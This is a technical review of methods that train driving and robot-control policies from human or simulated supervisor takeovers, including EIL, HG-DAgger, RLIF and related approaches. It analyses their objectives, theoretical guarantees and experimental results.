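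However, a score that doesn't distinguish between paths can also achieve the best fixed loss. If the learned score equals B for every action in every state, all three penalties are zero, because good-enough steps do not score above B, bad steps do not score below it, and no alternative scores lower than the supervisor's action. When B = 0, setting all five weights to zero produces this score, so the best fixed loss is always zero. The hinge penalties, as defined in *Expert Intervention Learning*, allow this solution, whereas the original constraints exclude it by requiring bad steps to score strictly above B.

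The usual fix is to require a margin, for example that good-enough steps score at least 1 below the threshold and bad ones at least 1 above it. Spencer and colleagues do not discuss this, and their trained cars clearly did not become indifferent between actions. But a small loss, as the theorem defines it, does not by itself imply few takeovers, so the case for EIL depends mainly on the experiments.

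### Learning to recover without learning to avoid

Spencer and colleagues illustrate the weakness of corrections with a toy problem. The learner starts in state s₀ and can go left or right. Going left leads to s₁, where it makes a second and final choice between left and right. The supervisor knows what the moves cost, but the learner does not. The supervisor considers s₁ not good enough, and takes over and goes left whenever the learner arrives there.

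There are four possible policies. Each bad state and each wrongly copied action costs one point:

| Choice at s₀ | Choice at s₁ | Bounds loss | Correction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 2 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 2 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 |

HG-DAgger uses only the last column, where three policies tie at zero. One of them goes left at s₀ and gets into trouble, so the supervisor has to step in every time. HG-DAgger still doesn't reject this policy, because it would have handled the trouble exactly as the supervisor does. The policy in the bottom row would act wrongly at s₁, but it never gets there, so the error has no effect. Adding the bounds loss rules out both policies that go left at s₀.

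The example is logically sound but makes EIL look slightly better than it is. In practice, EIL can learn from its labels that going left at s₀ was a mistake only if the bad window reaches back that far. If the window covers only the step at s₁, EIL labels the move that led there as good enough and has no more basis than HG-DAgger for changing it.

HG-DAgger is also at an unusual disadvantage here because it starts without demonstrations. In Kelly and colleagues' driving experiments, it started with 10,000 recorded human actions. A single demonstration from s₀ would presumably show the supervisor going right, which would break the tie. The argument is stronger for large problems, where the learner makes early mistakes in states that no demonstration covers.

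### Experiments with a simulated supervisor

The car had to follow a rough route around a rectangular track without hitting anything. The route could cut a corner or pass through an obstacle, so the car sometimes had to leave it. Spencer and colleagues trained separately on a straight hallway and a sharp right turn. Every method began with the same very bad weights and one complete example run.

In simulation, the supervisor's scoring function used hand-tuned weights on the same features that the learner used. These conditions are ideal for EIL because the supervisor follows the assumed rule exactly and the learner can match its scores. The experiments measured success as the average difference, over a fixed set of test states, between the supervisor's score for the learner's action and its score for the supervisor's own action. This is a value gap expressed in costs, even though the supervisor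 used an absolute threshold to decide when to take over.

EIL had the lowest error in both settings, whether Spencer and colleagues counted all samples or only those in which the supervisor supplied an action. HG-DAgger did about as well as DAgger with the same total number of samples and better with the same number of supervisor samples. HG-DAgger is EIL without the bounds loss, so the guessed labels evidently helped.

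The hallway was harder to learn than the corner. Spencer and colleagues suggest that its states are so repetitive that the learner takes a long time to encounter informative ones. On the physical car, the corner was harder, because errors in estimating the car's position made it difficult to clear.

### How strict the supervisor should be

Because the supervisor was simulated, Spencer and colleagues could also run an experiment that would be difficult with a person. They varied the supervisor's threshold from −1 (very strict) to 1 (very lax) and compared the learners after 200 time steps.

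Supervision worked badly when it was very strict or very lax. A strict supervisor gave more demonstrations, but the learner gained less from them because the supervisor stepped in before it could make instructive mistakes. With an infinitely low threshold for intervening, the supervisor drives all the time and EIL becomes behavioural cloning. A lax supervisor rarely stepped in, so the learner received few corrections and few bad labels. Spencer and colleagues conclude that an intermediate level of strictness keeps both the learner's error and the supervisor's workload low.

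The supervisor's bar values, such as −1, are positions on a hand-tuned scale and mean little outside this experiment. EIL does not need them. The learner's bar stays at 0 throughout, and the weight on the constant term shifts to absorb the difference. Changing the supervisor's bar changes which stretches of driving get which label.

The fixed budget of 200 steps also matters. With more steps, a lax supervisor would have collected more takeovers, and the best threshold might then have been higher. This fits the paper's discussion, where Spencer and colleagues write that "less is more" if the supervisor can be patient. They also acknowledge that people cannot adjust their strictness this finely.

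### A person and a physical car

On the physical car, the supervisor was a person, who steered continuously, but EIL requires each correction to correspond to one of the 64 paths. The system therefore replaced each stretch of human driving with the closest path by Fréchet distance. This distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one curve and a dog along the other without either turning back.

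The results for the right turn were:

| Driver | Supervisor samples | Total samples | Jerkiness | Mean distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | More than 1,680 | More than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| Human | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

The sample counts are the number of training samples each method needed before it consistently avoided collisions. Cloning still did not do so after 24 demonstrations of 70 steps each, which gives the figure of 1,680. Jerkiness is the sum of how fast the steering angle changes. Both jerkiness and distance to obstacles were measured on the policies after 24 rounds.

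In the physical experiments, HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions faster than EIL, needing the equivalent of 8 full runs instead of 16 and 28% fewer supervisor samples. It also kept slightly farther from obstacles. This contradicts the simulation, where EIL needed fewer runs and fewer supervisor samples, although Spencer and colleagues write that the physical experiments corroborate the simulation result.

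EIL's advantage was in smoothness. Its jerkiness was only 18% above the human's, while HG-DAgger's was 90% above. Spencer and colleagues argue convincingly that HG-DAgger weaved because its training data consisted mostly of abrupt recoveries, so it learned to drive as if it were always recovering. EIL also trained on long stretches of steady driving, labeled good enough, and on the swerves just before takeovers, labeled bad. Since the supervisor stepped in partly because of jerky steering, those labels contained information about smoothness that the corrections did not.

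A reviewer of the 2020 paper suggested that this may also explain why EIL was slower, because it was learning both to avoid walls and to drive smoothly, while HG-DAgger was learning only to avoid walls. Another reviewer thought the comparison might be unfair because HG-DAgger had used far fewer samples, but this seems to misread the sample counts, which record when each method first succeeded. The smoothness figures come from policies with the same number of training rounds.

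Cloning had the lowest jerkiness, lower even than the human's, but it never learned to avoid the walls, so smoothness matters only if the car also gets round the corner. The evidence also comes from a single corner and a supervisor who had trained to be consistent, and the published table includes no measure of variation. It reasonably supports the claim that the guessed labels improve driving style, but it does not show that they reduce the supervisor's work.

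### Supervisors who are inconsistent or late

In the original paper, Spencer and colleagues planned a user study of how less consistent supervisors affect the results. The 2021 version has a simulated test instead. The task was CarRacing, a simple video game seen from above, which they reduced to three steering commands at a constant low acceleration. The supervisor was a neural network trained on the game by reinforcement learning. It chose the corrective actions, and its scores for the learner's actions determined when it took over.

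The network could give similar-looking images very different scores, so it rated some bad states as good, and some good states triggered takeovers. EIL and HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger at first, but both then plateaued. EIL's final performance depended heavily on its initial weights.

The learner had the capacity to reproduce the supervisor's scores exactly, because its inputs were the eight numbers computed by the supervisor's last hidden layer and its 27 weights had the same form as the supervisor's output layer. The labelling was probably part of the problem. When a single anomalous score triggers a takeover, EIL marks the steps before it as bad even if the supervisor had rated them highly. But HG-DAgger doesn't use these labels and reached the same performance ceiling, so badly timed takeovers must also have produced worse corrections to copy.

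Spencer and colleagues regard the test as a good indication of how a novice supervisor would affect the system. It may be, but a novice is more likely to be slow or timid than to judge similar scenes very differently.

Ordinary drivers may well be too inconsistent for EIL. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) decided against interactive imitation learning for that reason when they built a cruise control that adapts to its driver. An earlier study had found that drivers intervene reliably at a few particular places, but not at other places of the same kind.

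They did borrow EIL's idea that the moments before a takeover should also be labelled as bad. When a driver presses the accelerator, their system extends the recorded change backwards in time by half its length, up to three seconds, and then averages the result with the car's original plan. In a driving simulator, 43 people were significantly more satisfied with the adaptive version than with the standard one, and intervened significantly less. The comparison does not isolate the effect of extending the change backwards.

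Late interventions may be a bigger threat than inconsistent ones. A third reviewer of the 2020 paper doubted that real people would step in as soon as the learner leaves the good-enough set, and another asked what a badly chosen window would do. Spencer and colleagues state that poor values of α_L and α_E "smoothly degrade performance to be similar to HG-DAgger." If so, the worst outcome of using EIL would be no gain over HG-DAgger.

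In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) got worse results than that. They trained EIL on takeovers that were often late, partly because the supervisor was told to tolerate more as training went on. Marking all the last 30 steps before a takeover as bad worked poorly, and so did marking only the last 5 as bad and everything else as good enough. The 30-step window evidently contained both bad and good-enough steps. In the end they counted only the steps outside that window as good enough.

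On a simulated four-lane highway with a human supervisor, the EIL learner covered about 130 units of distance on average, compared with 510 for HG-DAgger. All of its test runs ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85% of HG-DAgger's. The EIL learner was also the fastest of the five methods in the main comparison. Zhu and colleagues explain that when the supervisor takes over late, many dangerous steps are labeled "good enough", so the learned cost becomes too optimistic.

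EIL also did worse than HG-DAgger at controlling a simulated humanoid robot with a software supervisor, with an average reward of 2,433 against 3,344. The methods were close on two other driving tasks. EIL crashed or left the road in 30% of runs at a roundabout and 44% at an intersection, compared with 36% and 45% for HG-DAgger. The gap at the roundabout is about one standard deviation of the results, and the gap at the intersection is much smaller.

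The highway result shows that wrong labels can do more harm than no labels. HG-DAgger ignores the steps before a takeover, so it cannot mislabel them. However, Zhu and colleagues were testing a rival method, and late takeovers violate EIL's assumptions by design.

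## Treating the takeover as a penalty

EIL relies on a hand-set window because it has no rewards to put into the Bellman equation. Reinforcement learning from intervention feedback (RLIF; Luo et al., ICLR 2024) uses the takeovers as the reward.

### The algorithm

The learner drives until the supervisor takes over, and the supervisor may keep control for a few steps before handing it back. RLIF gives the last step before each takeover a reward of −1 and every other step, including the supervisor's own, a reward of 0. In the run where the car drives itself for 55 steps and the supervisor drives for the next 15, step 55 gets −1 and the other 69 steps get 0.

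RLIF adds all 70 steps to a growing dataset, retrains the learner on the whole dataset and deploys it again. The highest possible return is 0, which a learner can reach only by never causing a takeover.

The training has to be off-policy because the data come from the supervisor and from older versions of the learner. An off-policy algorithm can improve one policy using steps that another policy chose. Luo and colleagues use RLPD, an existing algorithm designed to combine earlier recordings with new experience. RLIF leaves RLPD unmodified and changes only the rewards in the data.

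The penalty then lowers the value of earlier actions. The turn into the blocked corridor fell outside EIL's window because the takeover came 18 steps later. Under RLIF, the −1 arrives 17 steps after the turn. If the takeover is unavoidable once the car is in the corridor, the turn is worth −0.99¹⁷, or about −0.84, with the γ = 0.99 that Luo and colleagues used in their experiments. A turn onto an open road is worth 0. With γ = 0.9, the bad turn would be worth only −0.17, so the discount factor now controls how strongly the penalty affects earlier actions.

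These labels do not quite match the takeover rule in the simulations. The rule compares the actions that the learner and the supervisor would take in the current state. A takeover therefore means that the learner's next action would have been bad, but the −1 goes to the action before it. The label makes more sense with a human supervisor, who reacts to what the learner has just done. In their theoretical analysis, Luo and colleagues assign the reward to the action that triggers the rule.

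### How a learner can surpass its supervisor

Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A method that copies corrections learns to brake hard at the last moment. RLIF penalises the driving that made the braking necessary, so the learner can learn to slow down earlier or steer around the obstacle, although the driver never demonstrated either.

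The same idea can help when the supervisor is clumsy. Suppose the car is drifting towards a wall and the supervisor, who always oversteers, has a margin of 1. A sound reference value function gives these values:

| Learner's action | Value | Gap to the best action | Gap to the supervisor's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct smoothly | 10 | 0 | −3 |
| Oversteer | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Hold course | 2 | 8 | 5 |

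HG-DAgger would copy the oversteering. What RLIF learns depends on which action the supervisor compares with the learner's. If the supervisor uses the best action, both oversteering and holding course lead to a takeover, so the learner can avoid the penalty only by correcting smoothly, which nobody has shown it how to do.

If the supervisor compares the learner's action with their own, as in the formula that Luo and colleagues simulate, they take over only when the learner holds course. Correcting smoothly and oversteering both avoid the penalty, so the penalty does not train the learner to favour either one. The supervisor's sound judgement therefore allows the learner to surpass them, but does not push it to do so.

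### What avoiding takeovers guarantees

The guarantee bounds how much worse than the supervisor a learner can be if it never triggers the rule, meaning that its value gap never exceeds δ. The bound is easiest to derive when the supervisor judges the learner by the supervisor's own value function.

Write V_E and Q_E for the supervisor's state and action values. Let the learner drive, passing through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, taking actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and collecting rewards r₀, r₁, r₂. Since V_E(s) is the value of the supervisor's own action in s, the value gap at step t is

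g_t = V_E(s_t) − Q_E(s_t, a_t).

By the Bellman equation, Q_E(s_t, a_t) is the average of r_t + γV_E(s_{t+1}). So, on average,

g_t = V_E(s_t) − γV_E(s_{t+1}) − r_t.

Now add up the gaps along the learner's path, discounting each one as in a return:

g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂ + … = [V_E(s₀) − γV_E(s₁)] + [γV_E(s₁) − γ²V_E(s₂)] + … − (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …).

In the brackets, everything cancels except V_E(s₀). The last part is the learner's return, whose average is the learner's value V_π(s₀). Therefore

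V_E(s₀) − V_π(s₀) = the average of g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂ + …

The learner's total loss relative to the supervisor is the discounted sum of the value gaps in the states the learner visits, a result known as the performance difference lemma.

The gap is zero wherever the learner and the supervisor choose the same action, and at most δ elsewhere. Let ε be the share of visited states in which the learner acts differently, with later states counting for less, as in the return. The loss is then at most

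δε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = δε/(1 − γ).

With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.1 × 0.2/0.01 = 2. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 100, so the learner loses at most 2 points out of 100. A learner that never agreed with the supervisor would lose at most 10.

The bound has the same form as DAgger's uTε, with 1/(1 − γ) replacing the run length T. The margin δ replaces u because a learner that avoids takeovers no longer takes actions that lose more than δ. If a wrong action could lose 5 points, an imitator that erred in 20% of states could lose all 100 points (5 × 0.2/0.01).

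The bound limits how much worse the learner can do than the supervisor, but not how much better. When the learner's action is better than the supervisor's, the gap is negative and reduces the sum.

It does require the learner to avoid large gaps completely. If the learner took an action that loses 10 points in just 1% of the states it visits, its possible loss would grow by 0.01 × 10/0.01 = 10 points, five times the original bound.

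The argument still holds when takeovers are noisy, provided the response probability is above one half. With a response probability of 0.95, even a faultless learner is sometimes penalized, but exceeding the margin raises the chance of a takeover from 5% to 95%. The learner with the highest expected reward is still one that never exceeds the margin, and an exact copy of the supervisor is one such learner.

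### The theorem with a separate reference policy

Luo and colleagues' theorem covers a supervisor who judges by a reference policy that may be better than their own. It says that a learner with the highest possible takeover reward satisfies

V* − V_learner ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ),

where V* is the value of an optimal policy, and V_ref and V_exp are the values of the reference policy and the supervisor's policy. The learner's actions may differ from the reference policy's more often than from the supervisor's, or less often, and ε is the larger of the two rates. The theorem assumes that the supervisor's own policy would not be interrupted.

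Suppose an optimal policy has a value of 100, the reference policy 90 and the supervisor's policy 20. With the earlier δ, ε and γ, the theorem guarantees that the learner's value is at least 88. In a corollary about DAgger, Luo and colleagues replace the minimum with V* − V_exp alone, which lowers the guarantee to 18. They conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger.

The proof does not establish this for a clumsy supervisor, because it uses a stricter takeover rule than the simulations. The proof's rule can trigger a takeover based on either the value gap between the reference policy's action and the learner's under the reference values, or the gap between the supervisor's action and the learner's under the supervisor's own values. The simulations instead use the gap between the supervisor's action and the learner's under the reference values.

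Under the simulated rule, a learner that copies the clumsy supervisor exactly has a gap of zero in every state, so it never exceeds the margin. Its value is 20, but the theorem would imply a value of at least 80 even if the learner disagreed with the reference policy in every state.

Under the stricter rule, both this learner and the supervisor would trigger takeovers. If the supervisor's own policy is never interrupted, each of its actions must have a value within δ of that of the reference policy's action. By the performance difference lemma, the supervisor can then be at most δ/(1 − γ) = 10 points worse than the reference policy. A supervisor worth 20, the kind that motivated the method, therefore cannot satisfy the theorem's assumption when the reference policy is worth 90.

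A simpler version does hold. Let the supervisor compare the learner's action with the reference policy's action, and drop the assumption about the supervisor's own driving. The lemma, with the reference policy in the supervisor's place, gives

V_ref − V_learner ≤ δε/(1 − γ)

however badly the supervisor drives, where ε is now the rate of disagreement with the reference policy. This corresponds to comparing the learner with the best action in the table above. But it asks more of the supervisor, who has to know what a skilled driver could achieve in each state and hold the learner to that standard.

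The proof has another, less serious error. Luo and colleagues bound the absolute difference between the learner's value and the supervisor's, which would mean that the learner could never be much better than the supervisor either. But a learner with a value of 100 may never trigger a takeover by a supervisor with a value of 20, even though the difference is 80. The theorem needs only a bound on how far the learner's value can fall below the supervisor's.

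The corollary describes a policy that maximises RLIF's reward when the supervisor judges by their own values, the case derived above. It isn't really about DAgger, which copies actions and never uses that reward. Even for RLIF's own policy, a smaller upper bound on the loss would not prove better performance. The theorem's bound also isn't always the smaller one, because its ε is the larger of two disagreement rates.

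To show that the bound is tight, Luo and colleagues use a problem with one state and two actions, which give rewards of 1 and 0. The policy chooses between them repeatedly. The reference policy picks the good action with probability x₁, and the learner picks it with probability x₃. With γ = 0.99, their values are 100x₁ and 100x₃. The learner avoids takeovers if x₃ is at least x₁ − δ.

The published example sets x₃ = x₁ + δ, which makes the learner better than the reference policy and contradicts the equation that follows. It should be x₃ = x₁ − δ. With x₁ = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the reference policy then loses 20 points relative to the optimal policy, and the learner loses 30. The learner's loss equals the bound of 20 + 0.1 × 1/0.01, where ε = 1 because the two policies differ in the only state. So a learner that avoids takeovers can do as badly as the bound allows, although one that always picks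 the good action also avoids them.

The guarantee is also weak for the relative version of the rule, which uses a factor of 0.97. When the supervisor's action is worth 100, the rule allows a loss of 3 on a single step. With ε = 0.2, the bound would be 3 × 0.2/0.01 = 60 points out of 100.

### Results with simulated supervisors

Luo and colleagues first tested RLIF on a six-by-six grid, where the learner had to follow a particular route from one corner to the other. They used value iteration, which computes values exactly, so approximation errors could not affect the result. After 20 rounds of five runs each, the learner's values differed from the true ones, but its actions matched the best policy all along the route.

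They then used three standard simulated tasks: the pen-turning hand and walking robot (Walker) from earlier, and a one-legged hopping robot (Hopper). Training lasted 100 rounds of five runs. The supervisors were policies of different skill, and the table gives their approximate scores when doing the task themselves. The pen scores are success rates in per cent, and the others are scaled so that a reference optimal controller scores 100.

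| Task | Supervisor | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger | HG-DAgger, random takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| Pen | 40 | 80.9 | 34.1 | 60.0 | 29.3 |
| Pen | 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 | 9.5 |
| Walker | 110 | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 | 112.7 |
| Walker | 70 | 99.7 | 75.6 | 44.8 | 69.7 |
| Walker | 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 | 19.7 |
| Hopper | 110 | 109.2 | 93.8 | 80.3 | 86.9 |
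| Hopper | 40 | 108.4 | 103.9 | 40.7 | 42.7 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 | 24.4 |

On the two locomotion tasks, RLIF with value-based takeovers did nearly as well under a weak supervisor as under a strong one. With a supervisor that could barely hop, the learner slightly outperformed the reference controller. HG-DAgger scored lower with less skilled supervisors, as expected of a method that copies corrections. On the pen task, however, RLIF's success rate dropped from 88.5% to 64.0% as the supervisor got worse.

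Luo and colleagues describe RLIF as two to three times better on average than the best DAgger variants, but their averages show a smaller advantage on two of the tasks. RLIF scored 1.4 times as much as the better HG-DAgger column on the pen task, 1.5 times as much on Walker and 2.1 times as much on Hopper. HG-DAgger with random takeovers slightly outscored RLIF on Walker with the strongest supervisor, though the difference is within the reported variation.

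The main comparison, between RLIF and HG-DAgger, changes both the learning method and the takeover rule. RLIF received takeovers based on the reference value function, while HG-DAgger's takeovers depended on the distance between actions or came at random. HG-DAgger might have done better with value-based takeovers, but Luo and colleagues do not report that combination. Comparing takeover rules within RLIF is cleaner because the learning method stays the same. Value-based takeovers beat random ones in every row, by 84 points for the weakest Walker supervisor but by only 2 or 3 for the strongest. This is good evidence that the timing of a takeover can carry useful information when the supervisor follows the value-based rule.

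#### The starting data

Random takeovers don't depend on how well the learner is acting, yet RLIF scored 75 with them on Hopper under a supervisor that scored about 15. The variation was large, at 29 points, but the initial training data probably explains the high score. RLIF's dataset started with recordings of expert policies (50 runs for the pen task, 50 for Hopper and 10 for Walker), and the HG-DAgger and DAgger learners also trained on these recordings beforehand.

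Every step in the recordings had a reward of 0, while the learner's steps sometimes received −1, even when takeovers came at random. The rewards therefore favoured the recorded behaviour over the learner's, which may have been enough to move the learner towards the experts' behaviour. The same effect could explain why RLIF's learners did not settle for copying weak supervisors, even though the value-based rule would not have penalised them for it.

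Behavioural cloning, apparently trained on the recordings alone, is a baseline for measuring how much the supervisors added. It scored 54.1 on the pen task, 44.5 on Walker and 64.8 on Hopper. RLIF clearly improved on the Walker and Hopper scores, even with the weakest supervisors. On the pen task with the weakest supervisor, it improved by 10 points, less than the variation in either result. HG-DAgger with the weakest supervisors did much worse than cloning on all three tasks, so the supervisors' corrections seem to have been harmful.

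The results also depend on the reinforcement learning algorithm. Luo and colleagues ran a baseline with IQL, another algorithm that can learn from existing recordings, under the same value-based takeover strategy. It averaged 43 on the pen task, 38 on Walker and 27 on Hopper, while RLIF with RLPD averaged 78, 104 and 109. Luo and colleagues say that RLIF could in principle use many algorithms, but informative takeovers were evidently not enough to make IQL work.

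### Degrading the reference value function

The main results also assume excellent judgement. The scores given earlier for the weakest Walker supervisor showed how much RLIF depends on the reference value function. The full results cover all three supervisors:

| Supervisor | Data from a policy scoring 10 | Data from a policy scoring 60 | Data from a policy scoring 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 78.9 ± 50.0 | 85.9 ± 19.3 | 109.0 ± 5.3 |
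| Middle | 38.8 ± 20.3 | 71.2 ± 22.0 | 99.7 ± 5.9 |
| Weakest | 33.6 ± 9.6 | 66.8 ± 8.2 | 102.9 ± 2.3 |

The last column is identical to RLIF's Walker results in the main comparison, so those results came from the best of the three reference functions. With the worst function, learners trained with the middle and weakest supervisors scored below the 44.5 that cloning achieved without a supervisor, but the scores vary enough that the difference may be due to chance.

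Supervisor skill seemed to matter more when the reference function was poor. In that case, the learner trained by the strongest supervisor scored more than twice as high as the one trained by the weakest, perhaps because good demonstrations partly made up for badly chosen takeovers. This comparison is uncertain because the higher-scoring learner's scores varied enormously.

(The skill of the middle supervisor is unclear. The ablation table labels it as 40 and the main table as 70, although the scores are the same to the last digit.)

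### A person and a robot arm

Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF with a human supervisor and a real robot arm. The tasks were the peg insertion described earlier and unfolding a cloth by hooking it and pulling it open. The learner used images from two cameras on the arm and sent ten commands a second, for at most five seconds per attempt. The supervisor took control by touching the 3D mouse and returned it by letting go. Training started from five imperfect demonstrations.

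The learner reached a 100% success rate on the peg task after six rounds, which took 20 minutes including resets and pauses, and 95% on the cloth task after seven rounds. Each figure comes from 20 trials. Twenty successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate of about 86%, but the peg result is still impressive for such a precise task with no programmed reward.

This experiment could not confirm that the model "actually reflects real human interventions", although Luo and colleagues say they ran it for that purpose. They report no reference value function for either robot task, so there was no value gap to compare with the moments when the person took over. The supervisor intervened when the learner appeared to be performing suboptimally, an instruction that many different rules would satisfy.

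One person might take over whenever the peg is heading for the wrong place, another when it has stopped getting closer to the hole, and a third only when it is about to hit the board. A learner that goes straight to the hole and inserts the peg avoids takeovers by all three. RLIF can succeed with any of them as long as bad behaviour leads to takeovers more often than good behaviour does, so we cannot infer from its success which rule the person followed.

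The simulations cannot settle the question either, because the supervisor was a program that followed the assumed rule. On the pen task, takeovers became rarer as the learner improved, which Luo and colleagues see as support for their model. The decline shows that the programmed takeovers tracked the learner's progress, but a program that steps in when the value gap is large will step in less often as the gap shrinks.

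Later work has found RLIF less dependable. In simulations by Pronovost and colleagues, it did badly when takeovers were delayed or carried little information about the task. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' experiments with four human supervisors, it failed to learn within the allotted steps. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the −1 for a takeover but adds a reward of 10 for completing the task.

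## What non-intervention does and does not imply

A non-intervention, or quiet step, is a step at which the learner drives and the supervisor only watches. RLIF gives nearly every quiet step a reward of 0, whether the learner drove very well or barely well enough. EIL labels most quiet steps "good enough". Both choices depend on what one can infer from a quiet step.

### One inequality

Suppose the supervisor follows the value-gap rule with margin δ and never makes a mistake. A quiet step then implies

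Q_ref(s, learner's action) ≥ Q_ref(s, supervisor's action) − δ,

and nothing more. In the supervisor's judgement, the learner's action is at most δ worse than what the supervisor would have done.

The recording does not include the value of the learner's action or the supervisor's. Suppose the learner's action is worth 5, the supervisor's 4, and the best available action 9. The value gap is 4 − 5 = −1, so the supervisor does not intervene, although the learner's action is worth 4 less than the best one. The supervisor knows of no better action. An algorithm that treats this step as an example of good driving trains the learner to repeat the suboptimal action.

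A step without intervention also doesn't show which action the supervisor would have taken, whereas a DAgger label gives the learner an action to copy. If δ = 1 and the learner's action is worth 5, the supervisor might have chosen the same action, a different one worth 6, or a worse one worth 2. The lack of intervention implies only that the supervisor's choice was worth at most 6.

What a step without intervention implies depends on the supervisor's takeover rule. Under an absolute threshold B, it implies that the learner's action is worth at least B, so the situation is not yet lost, but the action may still be much worse than the supervisor's. Under HG-DAgger's rule, it implies that the state is permitted, but nothing about the action. Under a value-gap rule, the supervisor may not intervene even when the car is skidding into a wall, if the supervisor could do little better. If the supervisor's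 rule is unknown, an algorithm can therefore infer very little from a single step without intervention.

### When the supervisor makes mistakes

With β = 0.95, RLIF's simulated supervisor intervenes 95% of the time when the value gap is too large and 5% of the time when it is within the margin. A step without intervention is therefore 19 times as likely (0.95/0.05) when the gap is within the margin as when it is too large.

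That is strong evidence, but the right conclusion also depends on how often the learner goes wrong. Bayes' rule gives the following figures for a poor, a decent and a very good learner:

| Steps with too large a gap | Quiet steps with too large a gap | Takeovers that were needless |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 32% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 84% |

As the learner improves, steps without a takeover are more likely to be good, and takeovers are more likely to be false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05 per step, the supervisor still interrupts a faultless learner about 10 times in 200 learner-controlled steps. An algorithm that marks the 15 steps before each takeover as bad could then mislabel as many as 150 of those 200 steps.

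If the supervisor's errors are independent, two consecutive steps without intervention and with the same kind of action favour "within the margin" by 19 × 19, or 361 to 1. But people's lapses tend to last longer than one step. If a supervisor catches every bad action while watching and never intervenes needlessly, but looks away a fifth of the time, one step without intervention favours good driving by 1/0.2, or 5 to 1. Ten such steps in a row favour it by the same 5 to 1 if each lapse lasts through all ten, because a distracted supervisor misses them all. The evidence also changes if people judge whole stretches of driving, as Teegavarapu and colleagues assume by making the probability of a takeover depend on several recent states and actions.

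### What algorithms do with quiet steps

Designers have made very different choices here. Besides HG-DAgger, EIL and RLIF, the table covers five methods:

- Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), from Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*
- Sirius, from Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*
- Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), from Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*
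- HIL-SERL, from Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*
- RECAP, the training recipe from Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*

| Method | Treatment of most quiet steps | Treatment of those just before a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Discards them | Discards them |
| IWR | Imitates them at a low weight | Imitates them at a low weight |
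| Sirius | Imitates them at a low weight | Gives them a weight of zero |
| EIL | Keeps their cost below the bar | Pushes their cost above the bar |
| RLIF | Gives a reward of 0 | Gives the last one a reward of −1 |
| PVP | Passes values back from corrected steps | Does the same |
| HIL-SERL | Stores them and rewards only task success | Does the same |
| RECAP | Labels them by estimated progress | Does the same |

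#### Imitating them

Mandlekar and colleagues argue that if the learner discards the steps where the expert did not intervene and trains only on corrections, its behaviour can change a great deal from one round to the next, and the new behaviour brings new mistakes. This matters most in robot manipulation, where tasks have bottlenecks such as fitting a coffee pod into its slot. A correction shows how to get through the bottleneck, but the learner still has to reach the place where the correction applies.

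IWR therefore imitates every step, but draws half of each training batch from takeovers and half from non-intervention steps. If takeovers make up 10% of the data, each takeover step has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each non-intervention step has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The non-intervention steps keep the learner close to its previous behaviour. Using them this way assumes much less about them than EIL's label does, because the old behaviour need not be good as long as it leads to states where the learner now knows what to do. However, IWR also imitates the steps that led to the takeovers.

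Sirius gives a weight of zero to the 15 steps before each takeover, which correspond to the operator's average reaction time of about two seconds. It reweights the rest of the data so that takeovers always make up half of the total, demonstrations keep their original share, and the other steps without intervention fill the remainder. For example, if the original data is 20% demonstrations, 10% takeovers, 10% steps just before takeovers and 60% other steps without intervention, the weights are 1, 5, 0 and 0.5.

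In two simulated assembly tasks, the learner did worse when Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues treated the steps before a takeover like other steps without intervention. It also did worse when takeovers made up much more or much less than half of the data. Sirius had a higher success rate than IWR on all four tasks, two of them on a real robot arm. One operator supplied the takeovers for each task, so the best weights may differ for other operators.

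The same study also tested the value of undisturbed runs. The team capped the memory at 500 runs, about 15% of the data on one task and 30% on the other, and compared five ways of choosing which runs to delete. One method deleted the runs with the most takeovers first, on the theory that undisturbed runs contain the best driving, and another deleted those with the fewest takeovers first. Only deleting the runs with the fewest takeovers matched or beat keeping everything, and the learner needed half as much training to reach 90% success. The undisturbed runs may well have been good, but they were apparently repetitive. The remaining runs also contained the most human corrections, so the test does not show whether the benefit came from removing repetition or from keeping those corrections.

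#### Passing values back

PVP gives quiet steps no label of their own. When the supervisor takes over, it records both the supervisor's action and the action the learner wanted to take, and trains Q towards +1 for the former and −1 for the latter. It also trains Q on all executed steps with a Bellman equation that has no reward in it:

Q(s,a) = γ × (the highest Q of any action in the next state).

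A step without intervention thus receives a discounted share of the value of later steps. Peng and colleagues justify using such steps by calling them "aligned with human preferences", since nobody intervened. The inequality doesn't support a claim that strong, and the equation doesn't quite express it either.

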